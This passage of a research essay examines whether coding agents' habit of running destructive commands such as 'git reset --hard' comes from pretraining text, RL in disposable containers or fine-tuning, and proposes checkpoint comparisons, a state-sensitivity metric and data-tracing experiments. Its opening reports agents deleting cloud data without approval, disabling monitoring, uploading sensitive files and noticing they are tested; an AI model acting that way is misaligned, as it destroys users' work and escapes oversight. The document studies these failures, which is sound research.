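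OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks, having each model continue from the same point while another model simulated the tools' responses. Automatic monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of the tasks for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Examples in this category include deleting cloud data without approval, disabling monitoring and uploading sensitive files, and the totals don't separate them. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The difference in flagged misbehaviour remained after excluding tasks in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness.

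According to OpenAI, misbehaviour in coding generally comes from eagerness to finish the task and from reading the user's instructions too permissively. This is consistent with training that rewards finishing tasks. However, OpenAI is describing how the models reason before they act, not what in their training caused it. People who write on forums are also eager to get a build working, so the models could have learned the eagerness from forum text.

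Astra's improvement can't show where a destructive habit comes from either. OpenAI says its alignment work on the model ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of rollouts in RL, and that training penalised unauthorised actions when they arose. To find the habit's source, researchers would want to change one of these and hold the others fixed.

### Selecting old behaviour or creating new behaviour

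Researchers disagree about how much RL adds to a model. Some think it mostly increases the frequency of successful behaviour that the base model could already produce. Others think it can also produce behaviour that the base model would practically never have shown. Few would doubt that a base model can write `git reset --hard`, so for destructive commands the dispute is about when a model uses them and whether it can combine familiar commands into a destructive routine that no forum ever recommended.

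Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for selection in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions of the same models after RL, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance q of solving a problem on each attempt, then

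pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 0.01, a model solves the problem in about 1 in 100 attempts, but has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. The RL-trained models did better when allowed one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when allowed many. The researchers concluded that RL had made existing solutions more frequent and had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

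A hypothetical example with two problems shows how both results can be true. RL raises the chance of solving the first from 30% to 90% and lowers the chance of solving the second from 2% to zero, so the average success rate for a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

The comparison's main strength is that it holds the base model fixed. It doesn't control the text the base model was trained on, so it can't trace a solution back to particular text. In mathematics, a model with hundreds of attempts may also reach the right number by faulty reasoning. This is less of a problem in programming, where it is hard to pass a set of tests by luck.

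Pass@k is the wrong measure for a habit because it records whether a behaviour occurs at all in many attempts, while the owner of a repository cares how often it occurs. Suppose a base model resets a repository with uncommitted edits once in 256 sessions, and RL raises this to once in two. By the logic of pass@k, RL has created nothing, since the base model already did this, but more than 99% of the resets would not have happened without RL. RL can therefore be responsible for most of the damage from a destructive command even if it only selects among behaviours the base model already has.

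Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) came closer to the question of habits in *Echo Chamber* because they also controlled the pretraining text. They trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch on known mixtures of open mathematical datasets. Some datasets contained solutions to word problems written as short programs and others had solutions in ordinary prose, so a base model trained on a mixture could answer in several formats. The researchers then applied RL, rewarding correct final answers.

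RL quickly drove the models towards a single format and nearly eliminated the others. The remaining format was usually the one that had been scoring best, but it also depended on model size. With the same mixture of data, smaller models tended to end up writing programs and larger ones prose.

Formats resemble command idioms because each is a stock method, learned in pretraining, for a job that could be done differently. A hard reset, a stash and a backup branch are such alternatives. If the result for formats carries over to commands, RL could turn a base model that spreads its choices among the three into an agent that nearly always uses one. Counting commands in the corpus would not be enough to predict which one, because models of different sizes came to favor different formats after training on the same text.

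There is also evidence that RL can create new abilities. *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia, continued RL for more than 2,000 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with tasks that included mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt, and the gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. However, the starting model had already been fine-tuned on the reasoning of a much larger model, so the study compares longer RL with an earlier point in post-training and does not control for the original pretraining text.

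In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled more tightly for what was new to the model. They invented text-transforming functions with meaningless names, so that the model could not have met them in pretraining. They first taught the model each function separately. RL on problems that combined two functions then enabled it to solve problems that combined more than two. Neither RL on single functions nor fine-tuning on correct solutions to the combined problems had this effect. The ability to combine functions also carried over to a number game, as long as the model already had the basic skills for it.

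An agent could combine commands in a similar way. Suppose a base model has learned from forums to delete a lock file, empty a cache and reset a branch, each as the fix for a different problem. RL might reward running all three in succession whenever a test fails for an unclear reason. Each command would come from forum advice, but the sequence would be new, so searching the corpus for it would find nothing.

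The arithmetic of advantages helps to explain why different studies see selection or creation. Take a simplified model that makes one choice, whether or not to use the command, and suppose that training adjusts the log-odds of that choice, log(p / (1 − p)). The expected change in each update is proportional to

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

If a command raises the success rate by 0.1, reinforcement learning pushes the model toward using it with a strength of 0.024 when it appears in 40% of rollouts and about 0.00001 when it appears in one of 10,000, a difference of around 2,400 times. With the same benefit and learning rate, raising the command's use from one in 10,000 rollouts to 30% takes roughly 470 times as many updates as raising it from 5% to 30%.

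A short training run would therefore mainly amplify habits that were already common, while a longer one would have more chance to amplify rare ones. Rare habits also depend more on luck, since a command with a one-in-10,000 chance per rollout would appear in fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight rollouts. Real models don't adjust each choice separately, so a rare behaviour can become more frequent much faster if training rewards something similar. A model rewarded for deleting `build` in thousands of rollouts may become more likely to delete an unfamiliar directory, even if it was never rewarded for doing that.

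None of these experiments involved a destructive command. A wrong attempt at a mathematics problem or a number game does no damage. The model also needs its new skill to get the right answer, whereas a reset is often only one of several ways to finish a programming task. Yue and colleagues' programming problems are closer in subject, but writing a program that passes tests differs from working in a repository that contains someone else's edits.

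*Echo Chamber* offers the most useful design to copy. Researchers could train small models on terminal sessions with known proportions of resets, stashes and backups, and then apply RL in containers. By varying the sessions and the containers independently, they could measure how much each contributes to the final rate of destructive commands.

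## Comparing training checkpoints to find when the habit appeared

Training a model of realistic size from scratch is expensive, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of one 32-billion-parameter model at about $2.75 million. But some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, which researchers can use to find out when a habit appeared. They could give the same situations to the base model, the fine-tuned model and several RL checkpoints from one family, and measure how often each runs the destructive command. If the rate is already high in the base model, the habit came before RL. If it rises only between two RL checkpoints, something in the training between them raised it.

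No published study appears to have compared training checkpoints to find when a habit of running destructive commands appeared. Such a comparison would be more useful for finding when the habit appeared than where it came from, because a base model could have learned the command from forum answers, build scripts or other agents' transcripts. Distinguishing these sources requires experiments that change the training data.

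### Pairs of situations that differ in one fact

Measuring state sensitivity requires pairs of situations that differ only in what is at risk. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a similar design, in which agents did the same task in two versions of an application that behaved identically but differed in how clean the code was.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to run the tests on the latest version of a project, and the local branch is two commits behind the server. `git reset --hard origin/main` would bring it up to date. In the disposable version of this situation, the working tree is clean and `git status --short` prints nothing. In the valuable version it prints one line, because the user has edited a file:

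```
$ git status --short
 M parser.py
```

The rest of the session is identical. The branch is two commits behind in both versions, so the reset has a purpose in each. If the branch were already up to date, a reset in the clean tree would do nothing. A model might leave it out for that reason, and it would then seem less sensitive to the user's edit than it is.

Researchers also have to decide whether the session already shows the output of `git status`. If it does, the pair tests whether the model uses that information. If it doesn't, the two versions look identical to the model until it checks. In an invented example, a model runs the reset in 10% of sessions when it has seen the edit, and in 60% when it has seen a clean tree or hasn't checked. If it checks only half the time, it will run the reset in 35% of the sessions with an edit. Testing both ways would show how much of the damage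 comes from not checking and how much from running the reset despite seeing the edit.

Counting commands can miss data losses. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a model's attempt to recover records from an encrypted database log. When the model opened the database, the database software deleted the log. A search of the session for `rm` or `reset` would not have found the cause, so researchers who run full sessions should also compare the files before and after each session.

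### Measuring state sensitivity

Let p_d be the probability that a model runs the command when the state is disposable, and p_v the probability when it is valuable. State sensitivity is the log-odds of the command with disposable state minus the log-odds with valuable state:

S = log(p_d / (1 − p_d)) − log(p_v / (1 − p_v))

The logarithms are natural. S is zero if the state makes no difference, and positive if the model runs the command less often when something valuable is at risk. Here is an invented example:

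| | Rate with disposable state | Rate with valuable state | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 20% | 0.54 |
| After RL | 60% | 55% | 0.20 |

RL has made the command more common and has also made its use depend less on what the command would destroy. If RL had only added the same amount to the log-odds with disposable and valuable state, the rate with valuable state would have risen from 20% to 47%. It rose to 55%, and the weaker dependence on state accounts for the other 8 points. If further training brought the rate with disposable state back down to 30% but left S at 0.20, the rate with valuable state would be 26%, compared with 20% before RL.

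Log-odds are useful here because differences between percentages shrink near 0 and 100. A model that runs the command in 95% of disposable cases and 92% of valuable ones has an S of 0.50, almost the same as the base model in the table. The user's edit affects both models' choices about equally, but this model has such a strong tendency to run the command that it usually does so anyway. The user would care more about the 92%, so a study should report that rate as well as S.

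A fall in S could mean that the model no longer represents the uncommitted edit, or that it still represents the edit but makes less use of it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, separated these possibilities for a different judgment, whether a person or an AI had written a German text. He used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states, to test what information the model held. The probes distinguished the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and on average post-training made the answers less sensitive to the difference. When the models judged whether negated statements were true, post-training instead corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. A probe for uncommitted edits could show whether an RL checkpoint with a low S still represents them.

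### How many samples the test needs

A few samples from the base model can't show that a behaviour is absent. By the same formula as pass@k, a behaviour with a probability of 0.005 per sample has about a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 500 samples, but only about a 5% chance in 10 samples. Someone who took only 10 samples might therefore wrongly conclude that RL had created the behaviour.

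RL itself draws far more samples. When MBZUAI trained its largest model on office work, each batch contained 2,048 rollouts, 32 for each of 64 tasks. A command with a 0.5% chance of appearing in each rollout would appear in about 10 rollouts per batch, so RL could start strengthening it straight away.

If the command never appears in 500 samples, its probability could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. With 10 samples, it could be as high as 26%. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, points out that sampling can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one, and suggests asking whether a behaviour is common enough to turn up within a realistic budget. For a destructive command, that means comparing its rate in the base model with the number of rollouts in the RL run.

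Measuring a change in S takes more samples than measuring a change in the rate. With 100 samples in each of the example's four cells, the rise from 30% to 60% has a 95% margin of error of 13 points, so it would be clear. The drop in S from 0.54 to 0.20 has a margin of about 0.86, more than twice the drop. Shrinking the margin to the size of the drop would take about 660 samples per cell. Those samples should come from many different pairs, because hundreds of attempts at one situation reveal little about how the model behaves in others.

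### Two studies that dated a habit

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) investigates where sycophancy comes from, the tendency to give up a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one. It tests 13 checkpoints from five model families on each multiple-choice question with and without an added line such as "I think the answer is B", and measures how far the line shifts the log-odds of the suggested option.

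Comparing checkpoints showed that two habits had different origins. The base models already gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to an unreliable stranger's. Post-training left this ranking largely intact, and 196 of 200 comparisons between suggestions came out the same way before and after. But when a user objected without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept their answer, while the post-trained models gave it up more often. This was already true after supervised fine-tuning.

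Destructive habits may divide in a similar way, so researchers should test a failed merge and an unfamiliar file as separate situations.

One of the study's controls, a line that named an option without endorsing it ("One of the listed options is B"), had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. The extra line in the `git status` output might likewise affect the next command just by mentioning a file. To check this, researchers could add a similar control, a third version of the situation in which the modified file is disposable, such as a log that the build generates.

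*K2-Horizon* is more relevant because it tracks an agent's behaviour in a live terminal across several stages of training. MBZUAI counted the attempts in which its largest model spent at least five turns in a row trying to interrupt, exit or kill a program. These loops occurred in 12.9% of attempts before RL, 11.6% after RL, and less than 1% after the supervised fine-tuning that followed.

RL left the rate almost unchanged but altered what the model did inside the loops. Before RL, 61.8% of consecutive turns repeated the previous turn's commands exactly, and afterwards 0.3% did. A study of destructive commands could miss a similar change if it counted resets without recording what the model did before and after them.

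MBZUAI could also link the disappearance of the loops to its training data. The released model had learned to wait, and in the sessions used to fine-tune it, the agent waited in 70.1% of turns after the terminal's output had stopped changing. In the comparable part of the earlier data, the agent waited in none of 446 such turns.

The share of turns that the model spent on checks, such as running tests or comparing files, fell from 17.4% at the end of the stage before RL to 11.7% in the final release. This is consistent with RL discouraging checking, but fine-tuning could also have caused the drop. The checks were mostly of the agent's own work, which differ from looking at what a command is about to delete.

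### Sources of error and how to control them

Base models often fail to keep to an agent's format. Yao and colleagues had to leave one out of their conversation test because it stopped answering with a letter. Later checkpoints can have the same problem. Before RL, MBZUAI's model produced 1.49 responses per attempt that the harness could not read. That number rose to 3.26 after RL and fell to 0.11 at release. The harness doesn't run commands from responses it can't read, so a checkpoint that is bad at the format can look more careful than it is.

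To avoid this, researchers can give every checkpoint the same transcript, ending where the next command should go, and multiply the probabilities the checkpoint assigns to each token of a fixed command. This method works even if the model can't complete a session, and it can measure very small probabilities without sampling. Longer commands tend to get lower probabilities, but the same command appears in both versions of a pair, so its length has little effect on S.

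Researchers should score several commands rather than one, because `git checkout -- .` and `git restore .` can also discard a user's edits. Scoring a fixed command also leaves out any reasoning that a finished agent would do before acting, so where a checkpoint can complete full sessions, researchers should run those too and see whether the two measures agree. In a similar check, Yao and colleagues found that the answer a model wrote matched the one with the highest probability in at least 98.5% of cases for every model except two base models.

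Transcripts from other models are harder to control for. MBZUAI's fine-tuning data came mainly from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, which had presumably been trained with RL. A habit that appears during fine-tuning could therefore have started in another company's training containers.

Such transcripts can also enter training before fine-tuning, during mid-training, when a model does further next-token prediction on more selective data. At this stage MBZUAI added 2.3 million sessions in which a Qwen model worked on code in sandboxes. The project was always in a directory called `/workspace`, and the new model picked up the habit of looking there from these sessions, not from forums or its own RL. On tasks that didn't state the working directory, it needed twice as many commands, and its pass rate fell by 40%.

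Developers often call the model after mid-training the "base model". Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data. Researchers who want to know what a model learned from ordinary text should therefore test a checkpoint from before mid-training, and search the later data for the destructive command. Even the pretraining text may not all be written by people, since about 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining data are synthetic.

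Prompts and sampling settings must match across checkpoints. Temperature controls how strongly the software favours probable tokens, and lowering it from 1.0 to 0.6 multiplies the log-odds of a choice between two tokens by 1/0.6. In the invented example, that would raise the base model's S from 0.54 to 0.90 without any training. The chat template, which marks the user's and the model's turns, could also matter, so Yao and colleagues tested every checkpoint with and without one. They found that the template neither created nor removed sycophancy.

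Another setting, top-p, can hide a rare habit completely. At 0.95, the software samples only from the most probable tokens that together account for 95% of the probability, so it may never choose a command with a probability of 0.005. MBZUAI used 1.0 during RL and generally 0.95 when evaluating the finished models. With those settings, RL could reinforce a command that never appears in an evaluation of the base model.

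Leaving a stage out of the comparison can also lead researchers to blame the wrong one. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares how often Olmo 3's checkpoints give unsafe answers. The rate rose during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a stage between fine-tuning and RL that trains a model to prefer the better of two responses. On one of the two benchmarks, RL then lowered the rate. The final Instruct model still gave unsafe answers more often than the fine-tuned one, so comparing only those two checkpoints might suggest that RL made the model less safe.

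The published base model may not be the one that the developers fine-tuned. *Coopshift* (2026) reports that the parent listed for SmolLM2's fine-tuned version is not the published base. Researchers should check for this mismatch before they attribute a difference between the two models to fine-tuning.

### What each training history predicts

The four possible histories of a habit would lead to different results. The table shows how many times in 100 attempts the model resets a repository with uncommitted changes, using the invented rates given at the start. It also includes a habit that comes from fine-tuning demonstrations.

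| History | Base model | After fine-tuning | After RL | After RL, without the harness's or user's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned in pretraining, little changed since | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Learned in pretraining, amplified by RL | 5 | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Created by RL | 0.01 | 0.01 | 30 | 30 |
| Prompted by the harness or user | Depends on how well it follows the instruction | Depends on how well it follows the instruction | 30 | 1 or 2 |
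| Learned from fine-tuning demonstrations | 0.01 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Real results will be less clear-cut. A model might have a rate of 5 before fine-tuning, 15 after it and 30 after RL, which would mean that both fine-tuning and RL contributed.

Several RL checkpoints are more informative than one. If RL neither rewards nor punishes the habit, its rate should stay roughly level across them. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports this pattern on a test of social stereotypes, where OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, scored 0.599 before RL and 0.594 after 1,200 steps.

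A habit that RL rewards could become common early in training, as answer formats did in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, or much later if it was rare at the start. In the simplified model used earlier, where the change in log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p), a command that goes from one in 10,000 attempts to 30% of them still appears in only about 1% after 99% of the updates. Even a late checkpoint could therefore look harmless. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that RL can also behave differently on easy and hard chess puzzles, so researchers should report results by difficulty as well as on average.

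State sensitivity (S) can help distinguish training histories that produce similar rates of destructive commands. If S is close to zero in the base model, pretraining on the text probably didn't train the model to distinguish disposable from valuable state. If S starts high and falls during RL, the training containers become a more likely explanation. If S stays the same while the rate rises, RL has strengthened the habit without making the model less sensitive to what it destroys.

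### Open models that allow the test

Several families publish enough for at least part of this comparison:

| Family | Stages that researchers can compare | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Pretraining, fine-tuning, DPO and RL | RL used mathematics and instruction-following tasks |
| Tülu 3 | Fine-tuning, DPO and RL, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 | Meta withholds most details of the pretraining data |
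| Olmo 3 | Pretraining, mid-training, fine-tuning, DPO and RL | RL did not take place in a shell |
| K2-Horizon | Pretraining, mid-training, RL and fine-tuning | Other models' transcripts enter before RL |

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is the natural place to start because Ettinger and colleagues released the data and checkpoints for every stage of training. Researchers can search the data for a command and then test the model trained on it. Olmo 3 also includes the RL-Zero models, which were trained with RL directly from the base model on mathematics, code, instruction following or a mixture. Fine-tuning demonstrations therefore can't have caused any change in their behaviour.

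Olmo 3's RL tasks involve solving problems and writing programs rather than working in someone's repository, so they can't show what a model learns from disposable containers. Olmo 3 can still serve as a comparison, because if hard resets became equally common in it and in a model trained in containers, the containers would not be needed to explain the increase.

OLMo 2 is older but has closely spaced checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses six intermediate versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct model, saved 60 steps apart. Where the published checkpoints are too far apart, researchers can repeat the training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes doing this with OLMo 2 1B, starting from the end of pretraining and saving a checkpoint every 200 RL steps. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026)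 lists the exact snapshot of each checkpoint it used from OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. This precaution is worth copying because developers can change the files published under a model's name.

Marin and Apertus are also fully open model families, and Ettinger and colleagues say that they publish data from throughout their development. In March 2026, Ai2 announced Olmo Hybrid, a fully open model with a different architecture.

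K2-Horizon, launched by MBZUAI (2026) in September, comes closest to the training that matters here. Its release includes 380 checkpoints, and part of its RL ran in disposable sandboxes. For office tasks, the largest model ran shell commands in a workspace, and another model graded the files it submitted. Deleting something the grader didn't check would not lower the score. MBZUAI also didn't penalize moving away from the starting model, so nothing kept an unrewarded habit near its original rate.

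The sandboxes may favour some destructive commands over others. MBZUAI built about 64,000 coding environments from pull requests and used 38,000 of them in RL. The agent that prepared the environments worked in copies of the repositories without Git history or references. If the finished environments also lacked these, `git reset --hard origin/main` would fail because there would be no `origin/main`, while `rm -rf build` would still work. RL could then discourage the reset without discouraging the deletion.

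MBZUAI also trained its largest model in an unusual order. It trained separate copies with RL in different subjects, merged them and then fine-tuned the result. Testing the released model therefore can't isolate the effect of RL, so researchers would have to test the copies from before the merge. The 32-billion-parameter model had no RL, but it was pretrained on the same text as the 7-billion-parameter model, which did have RL. A habit that appears in both probably didn't depend on RL, although the difference in size makes the comparison imperfect.

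The 7-billion-parameter model is the practical choice for a university laboratory. Its model card, MBZUAI's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, confirms that the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints are public. A first study could compare the checkpoints from the end of pretraining, mid-training, coding RL and the final fine-tuning. Comparing the first two would show what the other models' transcripts added. The changes between mid-training and the end of coding RL would show what the model learned from its own attempts, including during the mathematics training that came before the coding tasks.

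## Tracing and changing the training data to test the cause

Researchers can look for the text or rollouts that produced a habit by searching the training data for the words an agent wrote, or by estimating how much each document affected the agent's choice. Both methods only identify possible causes. To test whether a text causes the habit, researchers have to train models with and without that text.

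### Matching an agent's output to its training text

OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues built for the OLMo models, finds long word-for-word matches between a model's response and its training data. Starting from each position in the response, it looks for the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the data. This takes only one lookup per position because it uses infini-gram's sorted index, where the longest match is always next to the place where the response's text would fall. OLMoTrace then discards matches contained in longer ones, keeps the most distinctive of the rest and retrieves up to 10 documents for each.

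For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the search covers 3.2 billion documents from pretraining, mid-training and post-training. In a test on 98 conversations, the search took an average of 4.46 seconds per response, and responses averaged 458 tokens.

The tool is poorly suited to stock commands because they are short. It judges how distinctive a match is by multiplying the overall frequencies of its tokens, and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose `git reset --hard` has five tokens that each make up 1 in 10,000 tokens of the corpus, and a sentence elsewhere in the response matches for 12 tokens that each make up 1 in 1,000. The products are 10⁻²⁰ for the command and 10⁻³⁶ for the sentence, so the sentence takes priority even though its tokens are more common.

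A match also can't cross a line break, so it leaves out the error message a few lines above the command, even though that message may have prompted the model to write the command.

If the command gets through the filter, the user sees 10 documents drawn at random from possibly hundreds of thousands of matches. These show that the model was exposed to the command, but the model could have learned it from documents outside those 10. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes. The search also covers the dataset used for RL, but presumably not the rollouts that the model wrote while training on it.

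Longer scripts are more distinctive, but models often adapt them by changing the names. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) tested how well OLMoTrace finds the original code after such changes. They compared it with their own tool, HybridSourceTracker, which selects 100 similar snippets and then compares short sequences of characters. They took fragments from a collection of 100,000 code snippets, replaced some of the recurring names with random strings, and checked how highly each tool ranked the original snippet. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks, which would be 100% if the original always came first and 50% if it always came second.

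| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 15 tokens | 31.4% | 35.0% |
| 30 tokens | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 99.3% |

Each changed name interrupts a word-for-word match, so a long fragment breaks into short pieces that many files share. The same would happen if an agent copied a cleanup script but used its own project's variable names. OLMoTrace did better on fragments of seven tokens, about the length of a stock command, but neither tool did well at that length. Every fragment in the test also had one true source, unlike a command that appears on thousands of pages.

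### Estimating the influence of a document

Influence estimation approximates how the probability of an output would change if a document were missing from the training data. Retraining the model without the document would measure this directly, but nobody can do that for each of billions of documents.

Let M be the log-probability of a command in a given context, and L(z) the model's loss on document z. Suppose the training objective gives z a small extra weight ε. The best parameters then shift slightly, and M changes at the rate

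I(z) = −∇M · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇M and ∇L(z) are the gradients of M and L(z) with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing one of n documents amounts to setting ε to −1/n, so M changes by about −I(z)/n. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive the formula in full in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for explaining models.

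A model with a single parameter shows how well this works. Suppose the parameter is the log-odds of a hard reset over a stash, and the training data has 60 passages with a reset and 40 with a stash. The model gives the reset a probability p of 0.6. For a passage with a reset, ∇M is 1 − p = 0.4, ∇L is −0.4 and H is p(1 − p) = 0.24, so

I = −0.4 × (−0.4) / 0.24 ≈ 0.67

Removing one such passage should lower log p by 0.67/100, which takes p from 60% to 59.60%. The exact answer, 59/99, is also 59.60%.

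The estimate is far off when the whole idiom is removed. Adding up the estimates for all 60 passages gives a 40% probability of the reset, but a model retrained on the remaining 40 passages would never choose it, because they all contain a stash. Influence functions are accurate for small changes to the data, and removing every example of an idiom is a large change.

For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries. The K-FAC approximation treats each layer separately and replaces its part of H with two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it stores about 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion. Another method, TracIn, avoids H by comparing the gradients for the document and the output at several checkpoints.

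According to Barez and colleagues, approximation errors build up during training, results vary between training runs, and the largest models still require too much memory and computation. The more reliable versions of the formula also estimate the effect of reweighting a document while keeping the model close to its current state, which could differ from the effect of training from scratch without the document. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data.

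### Estimating the influence of a rollout

In RL, the model generates its own training data, so the rollouts are the natural data to trace. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes a method that scores each rollout's influence and filters out those that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which a reward for the right answer would miss. The method uses influence to improve training, which is easier than finding the rollouts that taught a particular habit.

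*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether influence methods could find the rollouts that taught a model a behavior. Nautiyal briefly fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10 examples to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". RL with GRPO then strengthened the association by giving a bonus to some of the early rollouts that contained the response. Nautiyal therefore knew in advance which rollouts the methods should identify.

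The influence methods picked out rollouts from the right training steps at four to five times the rate expected by chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size alone worked about as well, and in two of three runs it matched or beat the best influence method. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, and the bonus created such differences, so the steps with the bonus had larger gradients regardless of what the model was learning.

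Scoring rollouts individually gave unstable results. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, one model's rollouts scored 0.62, but a new set from the same model scored 0.53, which was indistinguishable from chance.

Retraining gave clearer evidence of the cause. In an earlier, closely matched setup, Nautiyal removed the responsible rollouts and trained again, and the rate of the behaviour fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random had no effect.

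A `git reset --hard` takes up only a few tokens in a long rollout, so the gradient for the whole rollout would mostly reflect everything else the agent did. Nautiyal found a more consistent signal in the gradient of a planted artificial word alone. Researchers who want to trace a destructive command should probably score only the command's tokens, though so far this has worked only for that one word.

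### Crossing two corpora with three kinds of RL

A direct test of the cause would change the text and the containers independently. Researchers could pretrain small models on an original corpus and an edited one, and then give the models from each corpus one of three treatments:

- no RL
- RL in ordinary disposable containers
- RL in containers that hold valuable state, with a penalty for destroying it

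All the models would have the same architecture, train on the same number of tokens and attempt the same programming tasks. They would also need the same brief fine-tuning so that they could use a shell.

The edited corpus could leave out the destructive idioms, or it could supply the conditions missing from the original. The terminal sessions described earlier didn't record whether the local changes were valuable. An editor could insert a check that does:

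```
$ git status --short
 M debug.log
$ git reset --hard origin/main
```

In sessions that end with a stash, the check would show an edited source file instead. The commands would be as common as before, but the model could now learn when each is appropriate. Removing the idioms tests whether a model has to read them to acquire the habit, while adding the checks tests whether the missing information causes it. A full study would need a separate corpus for each change.

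The table gives invented results for one edited corpus. Each figure is the share of test sessions in which the model destroys valuable state.

| | No RL | RL in disposable containers | RL with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Edited corpus | 10% | 15% | 8% |
| Effect of the corpus | 10 points | 25 points | 2 points |

These results don't support a single figure for how much of the habit comes from the text. Together, editing the corpus and adding the penalty lower the rate from 40% to 8%, a drop of 32 points. The edit accounts for 25 of those points (78%) if the researchers make it first, but only 2 (6%) if they add the penalty first. In each case, the penalty accounts for the rest.

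This happens because the text and the containers interact. RL in disposable containers amplifies a habit that the original corpus supplied, while the penalty suppresses the habit whatever its source. The interaction also appears in log-odds, where the effect of the corpus falls from 1.33 to 0.25, so it isn't a product of measuring in percentages. Researchers should also run the same tests with disposable state, because otherwise a model that had stopped using the commands altogether would look as careful as one with high state sensitivity.

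The models without RL provide a baseline for telling whether each kind of RL raised or lowered the rate. For the original corpus, the rate was 20% without RL, 40% after RL in disposable containers, and 10% after RL with the penalty, so the containers strengthened the habit and the penalty weakened it. If the baseline had been 38%, the containers would have added almost nothing to a habit inherited from the corpus. If it had been 10%, the containers would have accounted for most of the final 40%, and the penalty would only have kept the rate from rising.

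Two corpora that produce similar rates of a behavior before RL can still produce different rates after it, because RL can amplify the effects of differences in the text. Zhao and colleagues trained two small models on mixtures that included the same set of worked solutions, repeated four times in one mixture and eight times in the other. Before RL, the models used the format of those solutions about equally often. RL then made that format dominant in the model that had seen the solutions eight times and nearly eliminated it in the other.

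The penalty condition both adds valuable files to the containers and makes the reward depend on preserving them. Adding a condition with the same files but no penalty would separate the effects of these two changes. The files also need to appear often enough for the model to learn from them. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), models learned little about an uncommon type of problem when it made up at most 1% of the RL data, but improved substantially when it made up 10% or more. The study also held the RL tasks fixed while varying the pretraining data, as this design does.

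### Trials and training runs

A standard formula gives the number of trials needed to tell a rate of 10% from one of 15%:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680 per arm

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Detecting a difference between 8% and 10% would take about 3,200 trials per arm, while fewer than 50 per arm would be enough to detect one between 15% and 40%.

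The trials have to be independent, and 680 sessions with one trained model are not independent evidence about how it was trained. They show how that model behaves, but another model trained in the same way might behave differently. Nautiyal's three runs had identical settings apart from the random seed, yet the planted behaviour appeared in 100%, 40% and 70% of tests. That is a standard deviation of 30 points. If destructive habits varied as much, detecting the 25-point effect of the corpus would take

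2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.30² / 0.25² ≈ 23 training runs per arm

Three runs give only a rough idea of the variation, and a habit learned from thousands of pages might vary less than a planted word. But with one model per arm, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 25 points.

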